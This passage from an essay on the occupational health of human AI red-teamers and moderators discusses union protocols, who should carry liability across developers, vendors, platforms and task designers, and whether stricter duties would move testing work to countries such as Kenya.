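Unions treat distressing material mainly as a workplace hazard. In June 2025, UNI Global Union and an international alliance of moderators' unions published eight protocols for protecting moderators' mental health, including limits on exposure to disturbing material, an end to unrealistic quotas, and counselling that continues after people leave the job. A union can negotiate these measures for everyone at once, and they do not depend on each worker's courage to refuse. However, they are designed for workplaces where somebody can bargain with the employer, and a tester with five tasks would need five agreements.

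Support after the job ends is particularly important for US data workers, few of whom have any while employed. Only 23% of the workers surveyed by AWU-CWA and TechEquity had health insurance through their employer, and the researchers describe access to mental health benefits as limited or absent. For someone without insurance, screening for PTSD may only identify a condition they can't afford to treat. A company shouldn't start screening until it has arranged to pay for treatment.

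AWU-CWA and TechEquity also want workers to be able to organise without fear of breaking restrictive confidentiality agreements. Workers who can compare experiences may discover a pattern of illness before any one employer does, especially if they work for several companies.

### Who should answer for the harm

At least four parties could be responsible: the AI developer that wants the results, the vendor that supplies the testers, the platform that connects them with tasks, and the task designer.

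The case for holding the developer responsible is stronger than for any other party. It decides which harms to test and how many conversations to buy, and it can reduce exposure by fixing a fault early or using software instead of human testers. It also gains the most from the work and usually has the most money. Its best defence is that it may never have met the testers and can't see how a vendor's managers treat them, but companies often create this distance themselves. SOMO's *Kenya* describes how Meta routes moderation through outsourcing firms instead of employing the workers directly.

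The vendor meets the testers, sets their shifts, can move them to other work, and is in the best position to notice that someone has stopped sleeping. But it can lose much of its business if it annoys its client. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) shows how dependent a vendor can be on one client. A vendor that wants its testers to have fewer conversations about self-harm may have to choose between their health and their jobs. It may also have no money left when an injured worker sues.

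A platform can see a worker's tasks from many clients, so it is well placed to keep exposure records and warn workers about their daily work. But it often doesn't see the model's replies, and it can't count exposure on rival platforms. Making it fully liable might lead it to ban all distressing tasks, which would protect some workers but drive others to less careful sites.

The task designer knows the material best and should be responsible for the accuracy of the warning. The designer's institution should be responsible for the harm, because a student or junior employee can't pay for years of treatment, and several of the designers whom Qian and colleagues interviewed were PhD students.

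The developer should therefore carry the main liability, whoever signs the testers' contracts. An injured tester could claim from the developer, which could then recover part of the money from a vendor that had broken the rules, so the tester would not have to work out which company was at fault. If several developers had exposed the same person, they could share the cost in proportion to the hours in the tester's record. That division would be crude, since an hour of questions about tax is less distressing than an hour of material about torture, but it would be better than letting each developer blame the others. When a university runs the project for its own research, the university should carry the main liability instead.

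A stricter solution would be to abolish the subcontracting chain. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) discusses a proposal by Germany's upper house to make food delivery platforms employ their riders directly, and supports a ban on subcontracted labour in that sector. Direct employment would also settle who owes a red-teamer a safe workplace. But it suits a full-time job better than a two-day test by an outside chemist, and small developers may have no way to find testers in a dozen languages without subcontractors.

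### Whether stricter duties move the work abroad

The most common objection to this is that companies will go elsewhere. Kenya shows that governments take that threat seriously. *Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech* (Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) reports that Sama took its problem to Kenya's president after it and Meta lost their appeal. Tech workers say in a petition that the president then announced he would change the law to protect Sama from lawsuits. They also say that a senior politician confirmed that technology companies had threatened to withdraw their investments (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Kenya tech workers challenge bill that prioritizes foreign investment over worker rights*). The resulting bill was before the National Assembly in July 2026. *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections* (Kipruto, 2026) reports that labour leaders want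 three clauses amended because the clauses would shield multinational companies from accountability.

Companies can easily threaten to leave, but lower wages give them a much stronger reason to move than the cost of monitoring does. In the invented project, giving each of the 40 testers three ten-minute questionnaires would cost $400 in wages. If each questionnaire flagged seven people and a clinician charged $150 to see each of them, that would add $3,150. The total is about 9% of the $38,400 wage bill. Moving the work to a country where testers earn $5 an hour would save $28,800, about eight times as much as the monitoring would cost.

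Liability is harder to dismiss. If 40 testers each received the $4,600 average from the Facebook settlement, the developer would pay about $184,000, nearly five times the wage bill. The actual amount should be lower, because the Facebook moderators had usually seen far more distressing material than these testers would, but a cautious finance department might still prefer to hire testers in a country where they couldn't sue.

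A duty that applies only where the tester lives encourages this kind of move. If the duty instead fell on the developer, in the country where it is based or sells its product, it would apply wherever the testing took place. California could apply its safety standards to testing that a Californian company buys in Nairobi, for example, or a large customer could require proof of the same standards in its contract. Enforcement across borders is slow, as the Kenyan moderators have found, and developers would complain that foreign rivals escaped the cost. Convention 193 could eventually narrow that gap if enough countries ratify it.

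Developers might also respond by replacing more testers with software. That would be the safest outcome for health where software finds the same faults as human testers, though some people would lose their income. If software misses some of those faults, the developer would have to choose between paying for a safe human test and releasing a product without one.
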